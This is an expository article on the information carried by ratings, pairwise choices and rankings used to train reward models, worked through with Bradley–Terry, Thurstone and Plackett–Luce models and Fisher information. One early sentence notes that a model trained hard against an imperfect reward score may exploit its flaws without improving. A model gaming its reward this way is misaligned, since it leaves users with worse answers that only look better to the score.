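# How much information rankings, ratings and pairwise choices carry for reward models

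## Reward models, the judgements they learn from, and what counts as information

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a single numerical score. It is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a number instead of the next word. Developers train it on judgements of earlier answers by people or other AI systems, then use its scores to train a language model or to pick that model's better answers. The technique belongs to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for cases where people can recognise a good answer but can't write down a rule for one.

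Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual training process. Developers first train a language model to imitate human-written answers. They then collect judgements of the model's own answers and fit a reward model to those judgements. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. They add the penalty because a model trained hard against an imperfect score may exploit the score's flaws without improving at all. Developers collect judgements because tone and safety have no single correct answer to imitate, and because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

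The score also has a simpler use, in best-of-N sampling. The language model writes N answers, the reward model scores them all, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) covers this method alongside training.

Rewards can also come from other sources. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that a program can check many answers in mathematics and coding against a known solution, and that a language model can mark answers to open-ended tasks against a list of written criteria. Reward models trained on preferences are used for tasks where correctness isn't what matters, or is only part of what matters.

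Their training data therefore differ from an answer key. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, stresses that preference data are judgements made under instructions and time pressure, that two reasonable judges may disagree, and that a judge may reward a confident answer that is wrong. A developer who shows the same two answers to ten judges should expect a split vote. Any score has to be inferred from these noisy judgements, and how well that works depends on what the developer asked the judges to do.

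### One prompt, judged three ways

Suppose the prompt is "Why do we have leap years?" and a language model has written four answers:

- **A.** The Earth takes about 365.24 days to go round the Sun. A 365-day calendar would slip by nearly a day every four years, so we add one.
- **B.** Because the year is a little longer than 365 days.
- **C.** A leap year has 366 days, and the extra day is 29 February.
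- **D.** Because the Moon slows the Earth down by a day every four years.

A *rating* is a number or category for one answer by itself. On Lambert's sample scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), a judge might give answer A a 5, B a 4, C a 2 and D a 1. A *pairwise choice* is a judgement of which of two answers is better. For example, the judge picks B when shown B and C. A *ranking of K* is one judge's ordering of K answers from best to worst, which here is A, B, C, D.

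The ratings show that this judge thought two of the answers were good and two were bad. The ranking does not show this, because the judge could also have ranked four excellent answers or four wrong ones. Lambert makes the same point about the "chosen" answer in a preference dataset, which is better than the alternatives shown but may still be incorrect. A weakness of ratings is that one judge's 4 may be another judge's 3.

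Developers mostly train on relative judgements and keep ratings, if they have them, as extra data. For InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI had judges rank four to nine answers to each prompt, mainly to collect comparisons faster. A ranking of K answers implies K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four answers yield six pairs and nine yield 36.

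Some newer systems learn from both ratings and rankings. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a "generative" reward model, which writes an assessment before it scores. It is trained to match human ratings of helpfulness and the human ranking of two answers. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a reward model of this type compares every pair among the answers to a prompt. For four answers, it makes six comparisons, whereas a human judge would more likely rank all four once.

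### From choices to scores

To turn choices into scores, a developer needs a rule connecting the two. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that A beats B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B

A has a 50% chance of winning when the scores are equal, 73% when its score is 1 higher, 88% when it is 2 higher, and 95% when it is 3 higher. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score changes none of the probabilities. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and the InstructGPT team shifted its scores so that human-written answers averaged zero. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) notes that the same formula follows from the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining item. The older Thurstonian model instead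 assumes normally distributed noise in how a judge perceives each item.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices judges actually made become probable. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

loss = −ln P(winner beats loser)

Say the reward model scores B one point above C, which gives B a 0.73 probability of being chosen. If the judge chose B, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, and its gradient widens the gap between the scores with a strength of 0.27. If the judge chose C, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and its gradient narrows the gap with a strength of 0.73. In both cases the strength equals the probability the model gave to the other choice, so a choice it predicted with near certainty barely changes the scores.

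Giving each answer a single score assumes that preferences don't form cycles, but they can. If judges usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores reproduce their choices. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, looked for such cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people choose between the answers of two language models. Across 32 models and 15,001 decisive votes, cycles made up 4.2% of the squared log odds, against an average of 2.5% in simulations with sampling noise alone. The misfit is therefore probably real, although the votes pool many prompts and voters, and pooling can itself produce cycles. It is also small, since the best set of single scores lost 0.0034 bits per comparison. For votes pooled like this, Bradley–Terry looks like an adequate approximation.

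### Fisher information and bits

*Fisher information* measures how precisely data can estimate an unknown score. Its inverse is the smallest variance that an unbiased estimate can have. If a set of judgements carries Fisher information of 25 about a score gap, no unbiased estimate of the gap can have a standard error below 1/√25, or 0.2. Information from independent judgements adds up, which makes it a natural measure for comparing them.

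For one pairwise choice under the Bradley–Terry model, the Fisher information about the gap is p(1−p), where p is the probability that A wins. This information is the square of the rate at which p changes with the gap, divided by the variance of the result. In the logistic model, the rate and the variance both equal p(1−p), so the information does too. Its maximum is 1/4, when A and B are equally likely to win.

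| Score gap | Chance that A wins | Fisher information of one choice | Smallest standard error after 100 independent choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.47 |

One choice between evenly matched answers carries more information than five choices between answers three points apart. If A is three points better than D, it is easy to predict that A will win, and seeing it win again hardly narrows down how much better it is.

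The number of different records a judge could have produced is a separate count that is easy to confuse with this one. A record with M possible values holds at most log2(M) bits, so one pairwise choice, with two possible values, holds at most 1 bit. A ranking of four answers has 4! = 24 possible orders and holds at most log2(24), or about 4.6 bits. Six separate pairwise choices among the same four answers could come out in 64 ways and hold at most 6 bits. The ranking also implies a result for all six pairs, but it holds less because only 24 of the 64 patterns fit an order; the other 40 contain a cycle. Once the judge has put A above B, B above C and C above D, the remaining three pairs follow. *Covariate-dependent Joint Modeling of Multivariate Ordinal Preferences* (2026) notes that the complete set of pairwise comparisons derived from a ranking holds exactly the same information as the ranking.

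This count measures only how many different records a judge could produce. Four ratings on a five-point scale score highest, with 625 possible records, or 9.3 bits, but a judge who chose ratings uniformly at random would also produce all 9.3 bits. Xing proves the general point for pairwise choices, using a model in which a judge responds to the true quality gap multiplied by an attention factor β. The Fisher information of a choice is then β²p(1−p), so halving the attention leaves a quarter of the information for the same p. At zero attention, with no built-in lean to either side, the choice is a fair coin toss, which carries one full bit but no information about quality.

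This also means that an even split in the table above is the most informative result only if the judges could see the difference between the answers. If answer A contained a subtle error that most judges missed, the vote might also divide evenly, and the Bradley–Terry fit would score the two answers as equally good. Votes alone cannot distinguish this case from one where the answers really are equally good. The p(1−p) figure is best read as how much information a choice carries when the model holds. Adding these figures up also requires the choices to be independent, and six pairs taken from one judge's ranking are not.

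### Essays in hand and answers not yet written

Education researchers work on the same measurement problem under the name *comparative judgement*. *Comparative judgement in education research* (Jones and Davies, 2023) describes a procedure in which an assessor reads two pieces of student writing and decides which is better. Several assessors make many such decisions, and a Bradley–Terry fit then gives each piece a score with a standard error. The procedure relies on an assumption that dates back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927, that people are consistent in relative judgements but not in absolute ones, so that they agree on which of two objects is heavier even when they disagree about what each weighs.

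A hundred essays make 4,950 possible pairs, but assessors need to compare only a fraction of them. A common guideline is ten comparisons per essay, or 1,000 in all. Each comparison involves two essays, so each essay appears about twenty times. Jones and Davies compute an essay's standard error as 1/√Σp(1−p), where the sum over its comparisons is the Fisher information. In their worked example, a comparison in which one essay has a 53% chance of winning adds 0.249 to the sum, and one in which it has a 91% chance adds 0.082. Twenty comparisons of the first kind would give a standard error of about 0.45, and twenty of the second about 0.78, on a scale where scores typically have a standard deviation of about 2.5.

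The main difference is that an examiner wants scores for the essays in hand, while a reward model must constantly score new outputs that nobody has judged. The RLHF stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, took prompts from a well-known human preference dataset, ignored its labels, and used an existing reward model to score every new answer the language model produced. It left out instruction-following prompts because the reward model could not reliably tell whether an answer met complex constraints.

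Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) quantify the contrast in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*. Chatbot Arena resembles essay marking, with more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, or over 26,000 for each model on average. In a reward model's training data, an answer is typically compared only once, with one other answer. That makes N/2 comparisons for N answers, whereas estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N. A single choice cannot give a finite estimate of the gap between two scores, because the best Bradley–Terry fit to one win and no losses is an infinite gap.

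Reward models avoid this by computing each score from features of the text instead of estimating it separately. In the simplest version, which Liu and colleagues write out, the score is a weighted sum of numbers that a language model derives from the prompt and the answer (4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA). Fitting the weights is a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. A choice between two answers about leap years therefore changes the weights, which also changes the score of an answer about tides.

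This changes which judgements are informative. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) treats the linear case, in which each comparison contributes p(1−p) multiplied by a matrix built from the differences in features. In an even contest between two nearly identical answers, p(1−p) is large but the matrix is close to zero. Such a comparison would help an examiner place two particular essays, but it teaches a reward model very little about anything else. Similarly, having a second judge repeat a comparison makes an essay's score more precise, but a developer might do better to use that time on a new prompt.

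Judges have limited time in both fields. How much can be learned from them in that time depends on how much independent evidence a single rating, pairwise choice or ranking provides, and on which judgements they are asked to make.

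## How noisy perceptions of quality produce a ranking

The Bradley–Terry formula gives the chance that a judge picks answer A over answer B, but it does not explain why a judge would ever pick the worse answer or how the same judge would order four answers. In Thurstone's explanation, which still underlies most models of rankings, a judge perceives each answer's true quality plus some noise and ranks the answers by perceived quality.

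### Thurstone's law and its simplest case

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone started from the fact that a person who compares the same two handwriting specimens more than once does not always prefer the same one. He inferred that a specimen's perceived excellence fluctuates around a most common value, which is its place on the scale, S. The standard deviation of the fluctuations, σ, is the specimen's "discriminal dispersion", which is large for an ambiguous specimen. The person prefers whichever specimen seems better at the moment of comparison.

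If the fluctuations are normal, so is the difference between two of them, and the chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = Φ( (S_A − S_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B) )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Thurstone wrote the equation the other way round, to get the gap in quality from an observed share of wins. He did not assume that perception is normal by nature. He defined the scale as the spacing that makes the fluctuations normal, and proposed testing whether one spacing does this for every specimen at once.

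The r in the formula is the correlation between the two fluctuations within one judgement. A judge in a generous mood sees more excellence than usual in both specimens, which makes r positive. A very fine specimen can make its neighbour look worse, which makes r negative. If the dispersions are equal and every pair has the same r, the correlation changes every denominator by the same factor and so alters only the unit of the scale. If r differs between pairs, treating it as constant distorts the scale.

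Case V, the simplest of Thurstone's five cases of the law, assumes that r is zero and that every specimen has the same dispersion. With that dispersion as the unit, the gap is √2 times the normal deviate of the win rate. If A wins 76% of the time, the deviate is 0.71 and the gap is 1. When the judgements come from a group instead of one person, the law also assumes that perceived quality is normally distributed across the group. Thurstone thought this was safe unless prejudices split the group, an exception that matters a good deal for AI answers.

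Thurstone warned against assuming equal dispersions without a test, and *Equally Often Noticed Differences* shows how that assumption can distort the gaps in quality. Suppose B is noisier than A by a factor of 1.5, and C is noisier than B by the same factor. B can then beat A 71% of the time, and C can beat B 71% of the time, even though the second gap in quality is 1.5 times the first. Case V, which assumes equal dispersions, would make the two gaps equal. In *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, Thurstone later gave a way to estimate each dispersion and a criterion for deciding whether Case V is adequate.

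### From pairs to rank orders

Comparing twenty specimens in every possible pair takes 190 judgements per person. In *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method* (1931), Thurstone sought to get the same scale from one ranking per person. Tallying by hand the pairs implied by hundreds of rankings was very laborious, so he estimated the win rates from how often each specimen landed at each rank. For every rank, he multiplied the share of people who gave A that rank by the share who put B higher. He then added up these products, plus half of the cases in which A and B would have landed on the same rank.

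Thurstone tried this on 370 people's rankings of twenty handwriting specimens. The psychologist Kate Hevner had collected the rankings and counted the actual pairs. Thurstone's estimates differed from her counts by 0.0078 on average. Since the calculation treats the ranks of A and B as independent, he concluded that r is zero.

The data don't support quite so strong a conclusion, because only pairs with a moderate gap in quality could have revealed a non-zero correlation r. Nobody ranked the worst specimen above the best, so the estimate for that pair would be right whatever the value of r. The same is true of two specimens with equal quality and equal dispersion, where the share of people ranking one above the other is 50%. An average over 190 pairs could also hide a few strongly correlated ones.

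The practical finding has stronger support. Hevner had also collected pairwise choices, and Thurstone reports that the two methods gave practically identical results. In *An Empirical Study of Three Psychophysical Methods*, which used the handwriting specimens, the win rates calculated from the law differed from the observed ones by less than 0.03 on average.

### Plackett–Luce in two forms

The Plackett–Luce model reaches a ranking by another route. *Modelling rankings in R* (2018) traces its double name to R. Duncan Luce, whose axiom about choices implies it, and to R. L. Plackett, who derived it in 1975. The judge picks the best answer from the whole list, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step an answer's chance is its weight, e^score, divided by the total weight of the answers still on the list. For three answers,

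P(A, then B, then C) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B) + e^(s_C)) × e^(s_B) / (e^(s_B) + e^(s_C))

*Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso, 2017) uses an example with weights of 14, 5 and 1, which correspond to scores of about 2.6, 1.6 and 0. If answers A, B and C have those weights, the total is 20, so A comes first with probability 14/20. B then beats C with probability 5/6.

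| Ranking | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 14/20 × 5/6 | 0.583 |
| A, C, B | 14/20 × 1/6 | 0.117 |
| B, A, C | 5/20 × 14/15 | 0.233 |
| B, C, A | 5/20 × 1/15 | 0.017 |
| C, A, B | 1/20 × 14/19 | 0.037 |
| C, B, A | 1/20 × 5/19 | 0.013 |

A is above B in three of the six rankings, and those three have a total probability of 0.737. Bradley–Terry gives the same probability, 14/(14 + 5). Likewise, B is above C with probability 5/6, and A is above C with probability 14/15. The match is exact for any weights and any length of list, because rounds in which the judge picks some other answer don't affect the order of A and B, and when the judge picks one of the two, the odds are 14 to 5 that it is A.

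Each pair taken alone therefore follows Bradley–Terry. But if the three pairs were judged independently with these odds, the choices would form a cycle about 8% of the time, and a ranking cannot contain a cycle.

The model's other form resembles Thurstone's. The judge sorts the answers by perceived quality, which is each answer's score plus noise, but here the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) credits this construction to Yellott in 1977.

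*Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) gives a third description alongside these two that makes it easier to see why they agree. Each answer has an alarm clock that rings at a random, exponentially distributed time, with a rate equal to the answer's weight. The chance that a particular clock rings first is its rate divided by the total rate. Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so after the first ring the remaining clocks behave as if they had just started, and the next to ring is again chosen in proportion to weight, as in repeated choice. Minus the logarithm of each ringing time equals the answer's score plus Gumbel noise, so the clock that rings first has the highest value.

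### Where the two models differ

Case V and Bradley–Terry make almost the same predictions for pairs. When the normal noise is scaled suitably, their win rates for score gaps of 1, 2 and 3 are within one percentage point of each other, so a developer would need a great many choices to tell the two models apart.

The probability of a ranking is easier to compute under Plackett–Luce than under normal noise. Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, write this probability under general noise as an integral with one dimension for each item, and note that Plackett–Luce is the only known case with a closed formula. For a ranking of nine answers, normal noise requires a nine-dimensional integral, while Plackett–Luce only requires multiplying eight fractions. Fitting Plackett–Luce scores to full rankings is also a convex problem, so the search cannot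 get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

With normal noise, we also have to specify how the judge produces the ranking. A judge ranking four answers might form one impression of each and sort the impressions, or might reread the remaining answers and form new impressions before every pick. Both procedures produce the same distribution of rankings under Gumbel noise, but Ragain and Ugander (2018) point out in *Choosing to Rank* that they give different models under other kinds of noise.

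Plackett–Luce gives a different model when the ranking is built from the bottom instead of the top. Suppose a judge works upwards, removing the worst answer first. To reproduce the table above, this judge would have to remove A first with probability 0.030, B with 0.154 and C with 0.817. Once C is gone, the same weights give odds of 0.154 to 0.030, or 5.1 to 1, that B goes next. In the table, however, the rankings that end in C have A above B by odds of 0.583 to 0.233, or 2.5 to 1, so no set of removal weights can reproduce the table. Luce proved in 1959 that with three or more items the two procedures agree only when all rankings are equally likely. Case V avoids this problem because normal noise is symmetric, so turning the ranking upside down only reverses the signs of the scores.

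The difference is small in at least one real dataset. Ragain and Ugander fitted both versions to 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and measured how well each predicted rankings left out of the fit. The average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, was 14.24 for the top-down version and 14.13 for the bottom-up version. For a time, this dataset circulated with its order described backwards, so anyone who fitted Plackett–Luce to it then was unknowingly fitting the bottom-up model.

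### Luce's axiom and near-duplicate answers

The remaining difference concerns correlation. The Gumbel noise in Plackett–Luce is independent from one answer to the next, and this is tied to Luce's axiom: the odds between two items do not depend on what else is on offer. Fan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Spectral Ranking Inferences based on General Multiway Comparisons*, write it as a ratio:

P(A chosen from the list) / P(B chosen from the list) = P(A chosen from A and B) / P(B chosen from A and B)

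This axiom and repeated choice from the top are together enough to define Plackett–Luce, as Han and Xu explain in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2023). The axiom is also known as independence of irrelevant alternatives, but voting theorists use that name for a different condition, that the group's order of two options must not change when a third appears. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues that standard RLHF also violates the voting condition.

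Luce's version gives the wrong probabilities when two options are near-duplicates. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) imagine three guesses at a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". If people are evenly split between dogs and cats, "dog" wins half the time against "cat". When "feline" is added, "dog" should still win half the time, while the cat lovers divide their choices between the two synonyms. Luce's axiom instead gives each guess a third.

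The error can reverse the order of the scores. In another of their examples, 60% of judges like one kind of answer and 40% like another, and a list holds two answers of the popular kind and one of the other. The 60% split evenly between the two popular answers, so each wins 30% of first choices and the third answer wins 40%. To reproduce those shares, a model that obeys Luce's axiom must score the less popular answer higher, by ln(4/3) or 0.29. If the model were fitted to pairs with one answer of each kind, it would correctly score the less popular answer lower, by 0.41.

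When a reward model learns only from first choices, a kind of answer gets the higher score only if it wins more often than its share of the places on the list. Here the popular kind fills 67% of the places but wins 60% of the time, so it doesn't get the higher score. Xu and colleagues prove a version of this rule for randomly drawn lists, which implies that a good language model makes the problem worse. If 80% of the answers it writes are of the popular kind, a reward model trained on lists of four scores that kind higher only if more than 66% of judges prefer it.

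They also produced the effect in a real reward model. The prompt was "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", which GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly and GPT-4 more informatively. GPT-4 also simulated the judges, with instructions to favour a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. After training on 800 lists with one answer from each model, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. When each list had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, its accuracy fell below 50%, although the simulated judges still chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. This agrees with the rule, since GPT-4 now supplied 75% of the answers.

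The reported experiment covers one prompt, with simulated judges and three similar answers on every list, so it shows that the failure can happen but gives little evidence of how often. It also used only first choices. Complete rankings do better in the example with 60% and 40%. If the same judges rank all three answers and break ties at random, the best Plackett–Luce fit gives the less popular answer half the weight of each popular one. The order is now right, but the gap is too large. The fitted model predicts that the less popular answer will win 33% of its contests with a popular one, when it really wins 40%. The second choices correct much of the error because a judge who ranks one popular answer first ranks the other second. Splitting each ranking into pairs, a method called rank breaking, would recover the 40% exactly in this example, but it can introduce biases of its own.

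### Do real rankings obey the axiom?

In the broadest test, Ragain and Ugander compared Plackett–Luce with models in which an item's appeal depends on which other items are still available. One of these, the context-dependent model, adjusts each item's score for every other item on the list.

On the sushi rankings, the best version of this model lowered the average negative log-likelihood from Plackett–Luce's 14.24 to 13.47, making a typical unseen ranking 2.2 times as probable. Giving every order equal probability would score 15.10, so Plackett–Luce's improvement over that baseline was only about half the richer model's. The gains were similar on ranked ballots from three Irish constituencies in 2002, with roughly 30,000 to 64,000 votes each. In Dublin North, the average fell from 8.36 to 7.59.

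Plackett–Luce predicted voters' first choices about as well as the richer models did, but it was worse at predicting the next few. Ragain and Ugander suggest that many voters list one party's candidates and then stop. A vote for one candidate makes a party colleague a likely second choice, whereas under Luce's axiom the first choice doesn't affect the relative odds of the remaining candidates.

These rankings pool many people, so they do not show that any individual violates Luce's axiom. Each voter could follow it with their own scores, and the pooled ballots would still violate it. Thurstone warned about split groups of this kind. The problem also affects reward models, because they learn one score per answer from many judges.

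More flexible models also need enough data. On ten smaller collections with 5,116 complete rankings in total, the context-dependent model did no better than Plackett–Luce (5.54 against 5.52), though a different flexible model did better (5.20).

### What correlated noise repairs, and what it costs

Thurstone's r can directly represent near-duplicates. If two answers say almost the same thing, a judge who overrates one will probably overrate the other. Suppose three answers have equal quality and normal noise of the same size, and two of them are near-duplicates. If the noise is independent, the distinct answer comes first a third of the time. Its share rises to 38% when the near-duplicates' noise has a correlation of 0.5, and to 45% when the correlation is 0.9. At a correlation of 1, it reaches one half, the share that "dog" ought to have.

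Correlation also helps explain how easily people notice a small improvement. Suppose one of two near-duplicates is better by a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. Judges prefer it 56% of the time if the noise is independent, but 67% of the time if the noise has a correlation of 0.9, because most of it then cancels. Fitting a model that assumes independent noise to the 67% rate would greatly overestimate the difference in quality.

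The first drawback is that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal the correlations. Thurstone noted that if every pair may have its own r, each observed win rate adds another unknown and the problem cannot be solved. With twenty specimens, 190 win rates would have to determine 190 correlations, 19 scale values and 19 dispersions. He therefore made r the same for all pairs, which removes the differences in correlation needed to model near-duplicates. Judgements of three or more answers provide some of the missing information, because how often the odd one out comes first depends on r, but modelling them requires the integrals that Plackett–Luce avoids.

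Thurstone's judges saw the same twenty specimens hundreds of times, whereas a typical answer in a preference dataset for reward modelling appears in one comparison. A developer therefore could not estimate a separate correlation for each pair of answers and would have to predict it from the texts, for example from how similar they are. A simpler but partial remedy is the nested logit model, which groups similar items and keeps Luce's axiom only within each group, though someone must decide what counts as similar. Developers can also remove near-duplicates before anyone ranks the list. This reduces the number of lists that Plackett–Luce models wrongly, but it also removes the close comparisons in which judges most easily see a small improvement.

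## How many independent pairs one ranking is worth

Ranking four answers gives six pairwise choices, and ranking nine gives 36. These choices are not independent, because the judge forms one impression of each answer and uses it in every pair containing that answer. The *effective number of pairs* is the number of independent pairwise choices, each made with fresh impressions, needed to estimate the answers' scores as precisely as the ranking does. For evenly matched answers under the Plackett–Luce model, a ranking of four is worth 3.8 such pairs and a ranking of nine is worth 12.3.

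### Why pairs from one ranking are correlated

Suppose answers A, B and C are equally good. Three independent pairwise choices among them have eight possible outcomes, all equally likely, and two of the eight are cycles. A ranking can produce only the other six.

When a judge ranks the three answers, A comes first a third of the time, which puts it above both B and C. Two independent coin tosses would both favour A only a quarter of the time. The covariance between "A beats B" and "A beats C" is therefore 1/3 − 1/4, or 1/12. Each result has a variance of 1/4, so their correlation is 1/3. If A beats B, the chance that it also beats C rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

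The two comparisons are correlated because they share A's noise. If the judge overrates A, the error helps A against both B and C. A's noise makes up half the variance of each perceived gap, so the two gaps have a correlation of 1/2. A ranking records only the sign of each gap, which lowers the correlation to 1/3. This figure is the same for normal and Gumbel noise because all six orders are equally likely in both cases.

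Under both models, the noise in a comparison comes only from the two answers being compared, so pairs with no answer in common are independent, even when the answers differ in quality. Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, use this fact to split a ranking of K items into K/2 non-overlapping pairs, rounded down if K is odd. A ranking of nine answers yields at most four such pairs, with one answer left over.

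Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) call this disjoint breaking in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*. They test whether two groups of people have the same preferences, and some of their proofs require independent pairs. When everyone ranks the same ten items, they take the rankings in blocks of ten and choose a different set of five disjoint pairs from each ranking. A block supplies 50 pairs, enough to cover all 45 possible matchups, and they keep one result per matchup.

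Disjoint breaking gives a safe count of independent pairs, but it discards evidence. The result of A against C is correlated with the result of A against B but still adds information, so the full ranking is worth more than its disjoint pairs.

### The worth of a first choice and of a full ranking

The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, each made afresh from the remaining answers. The ranking's Fisher information is the sum of the information from these choices, so we can calculate it one choice at a time.

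Suppose a judge picks the best of m evenly matched answers. Each answer has a probability of 1/m of being chosen. With the other scores held fixed, the information about its own score is p(1−p), or (1/m)(1 − 1/m). Over all m answers this adds up to 1 − 1/m. For a pairwise choice, m is 2 and the total is 1/2. Dividing the first total by the second gives

worth of choosing the best of m = 2(m − 1)/m pairs

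A first choice here spreads its information evenly over the m answers, and so does a set of pairwise choices that covers every matchup equally often. We can therefore compare their totals, because the two differ only in how much information they carry.

Picking the best of three items is worth 1.33 independent pairs, the best of four 1.5, and the best of nine 1.78. A first choice is always worth less than two pairs, however long the list. Picking the best of 100 implies 99 pairwise wins but is worth only 1.98 independent pairs.

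To value a full ranking, we add up the choices that produced it. A judge who ranks four answers chooses the best of four, then the best of three, then the better of two, which makes 1.5 + 1.33 + 1 = 3.83 pairs. In general,

worth of a ranking of K = 2(K − H_K) pairs, where H_K = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K

For nine answers, H_K is 2.83 and the ranking is worth 12.3 independent pairs. Once the list is long, each extra answer adds almost two independent pairs, while the number of pairs the ranking implies grows with the square of K.

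Hajek and colleagues derive the same expression differently. They assume many users each rank a subset of a large collection, and calculate the smallest error an unbiased estimate of the scores can have. When all items have equal scores, the information in one ranking is proportional to K − H_K.

Another of their results helps explain why the worth cannot grow much faster than this. They imagine an oracle that reveals the judge's perceived quality for every item as an exact number, on a scale that all judges share. For Gumbel noise, each number carries a Fisher information of 1 about the item's score. Because the scores have no natural zero, the useful total for K items is K − 1, the same information as 2(K − 1) pairs. For nine answers that is 16 pairs, and the ranking is already worth 12.3. No method of processing the ranking can extract more than 16 pairs' worth, because the judge perceived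 each answer only once.

Hajek and colleagues also checked the theory in a simulation with 1,024 items. They generated complete rankings, cut each one into random groups of equal size, and kept only the order within each group. With groups of two, each ranking becomes 512 disjoint pairs, and the squared error of the fitted scores was about four times as large as with complete rankings. The formula gives almost the same ratio, since a complete ranking of 1,024 items is worth 2,033 pairs, or 3.97 times 512.

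This ratio also gives a ranking's gain per answer read. Eighteen answers make nine separate pairs, or two rankings of nine that are together worth 24.7 pairs. If the judge reads every answer once, with the same attention in both tasks, the rankings give 2.7 times as much evidence. Rankings of four give 1.9 times as much. Sorting nine answers takes more time and effort than reading them, though, so these figures are upper limits on the saving in a judge's time under this model.

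### First choices from larger sets

The ceiling of two pairs has a parallel in research on finding the best item in a collection. Saha and Gopalan (2019), in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model*, study how many rounds a program needs to find that item. Each round, the program shows a set of k items and receives feedback, and it stops once it has identified the best one with enough confidence.

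When each round reveals only the winner from a set of k items, the number of rounds is proportional to the total Plackett–Luce weight of the k heaviest items, divided by k. The weights are scaled so that the best item has a weight of 1. If the items are nearly equal, this ratio is close to 1, and larger sets reduce the number of rounds by at most a constant factor. If one item has a weight near 1 and the others have weights near 0, the ratio is close to 1/k. Larger sets then reduce the number of rounds further, because each round can show that the strong item beats k − 1 weak ones.

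Ranked feedback helps in hard cases too. Saha and Gopalan show that a program that learns the order of the top m items in each set needs about 1/m as many rounds as one that learns only the first choice, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The sum for evenly matched answers gives nearly the same ratio. In a set of nine, the first choice is worth 1.78 pairs and the first three together are worth 5.24, or 2.9 times as much.

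The two calculations have different goals, since finding one winner does not require precise scores for the rest. But both support asking a judge who has already read nine similar answers for a full ranking. Naming only the best answer captures about a seventh of the evidence in that ranking, and naming the top three captures about two fifths. Han and Xu prove more generally that, when estimating scores, each further place that judges fill in reduces the variance of the maximum-likelihood estimate.

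### The cost of counting every pair

Developers who split a ranking into pairs usually fit a Bradley–Terry model to them. If they calculate standard errors as though the pairs were independent, those errors will be too small. We can calculate the size of this underestimate for evenly matched answers.

In a ranking of four answers, answer A has three pairwise wins if it comes first, two if second, one if third and none if last. All four places are equally likely, so the number of wins has a variance of 1.25. If A's three comparisons were independent fair coin tosses, the variance would be 0.75. The true variance is therefore 5/3 of the variance calculated by assuming independence.

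In a ranking of K answers, the variance of one answer's wins is (K² − 1)/12. If its K − 1 pairwise results were independent, the variance would be (K − 1)/4. The ratio of the first variance to the second is (K + 1)/3. The correlation between results gives the same ratio, because a correlation of 1/3 between every two of the K − 1 results multiplies the variance of their sum by 1 + (K − 2)/3.

This ratio also applies to the fitted scores, because the fit depends on the rankings only through each answer's number of wins. Han and Xu show that the split-pair estimate chooses scores for which each answer's expected rank matches its average observed rank, and an answer's rank is K minus its number of wins. This is also why the method still finds the right scores on Plackett–Luce data, even though it wrongly assumes the pairs are independent. Random error in the wins becomes random error in the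 scores, so the variance of the scores is (K + 1)/3 times what the independent-pairs formula gives.

Standard errors are therefore too small by a factor of √((K + 1)/3). For rankings of four, the factor is 1.29, and a supposed 95% confidence interval contains the true value about 87% of the time. For rankings of nine, it is 1.83, and coverage falls to about 72%. Collecting more rankings doesn't fix this, since the true and reported standard errors shrink at the same rate.

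Dividing the number of implied pairs by the same ratio gives the worth of the split-pair estimate:

worth after splitting = K(K − 1)/2 ÷ (K + 1)/3 = 3K(K − 1) / (2(K + 1)) pairs

| Answers ranked | Pairs implied | Disjoint pairs | Worth of the full ranking | Worth after splitting into all pairs | Factor by which standard errors are too small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.33 | 2.25 | 1.15 |
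| 4 | 6 | 2 | 3.83 | 3.60 | 1.29 |
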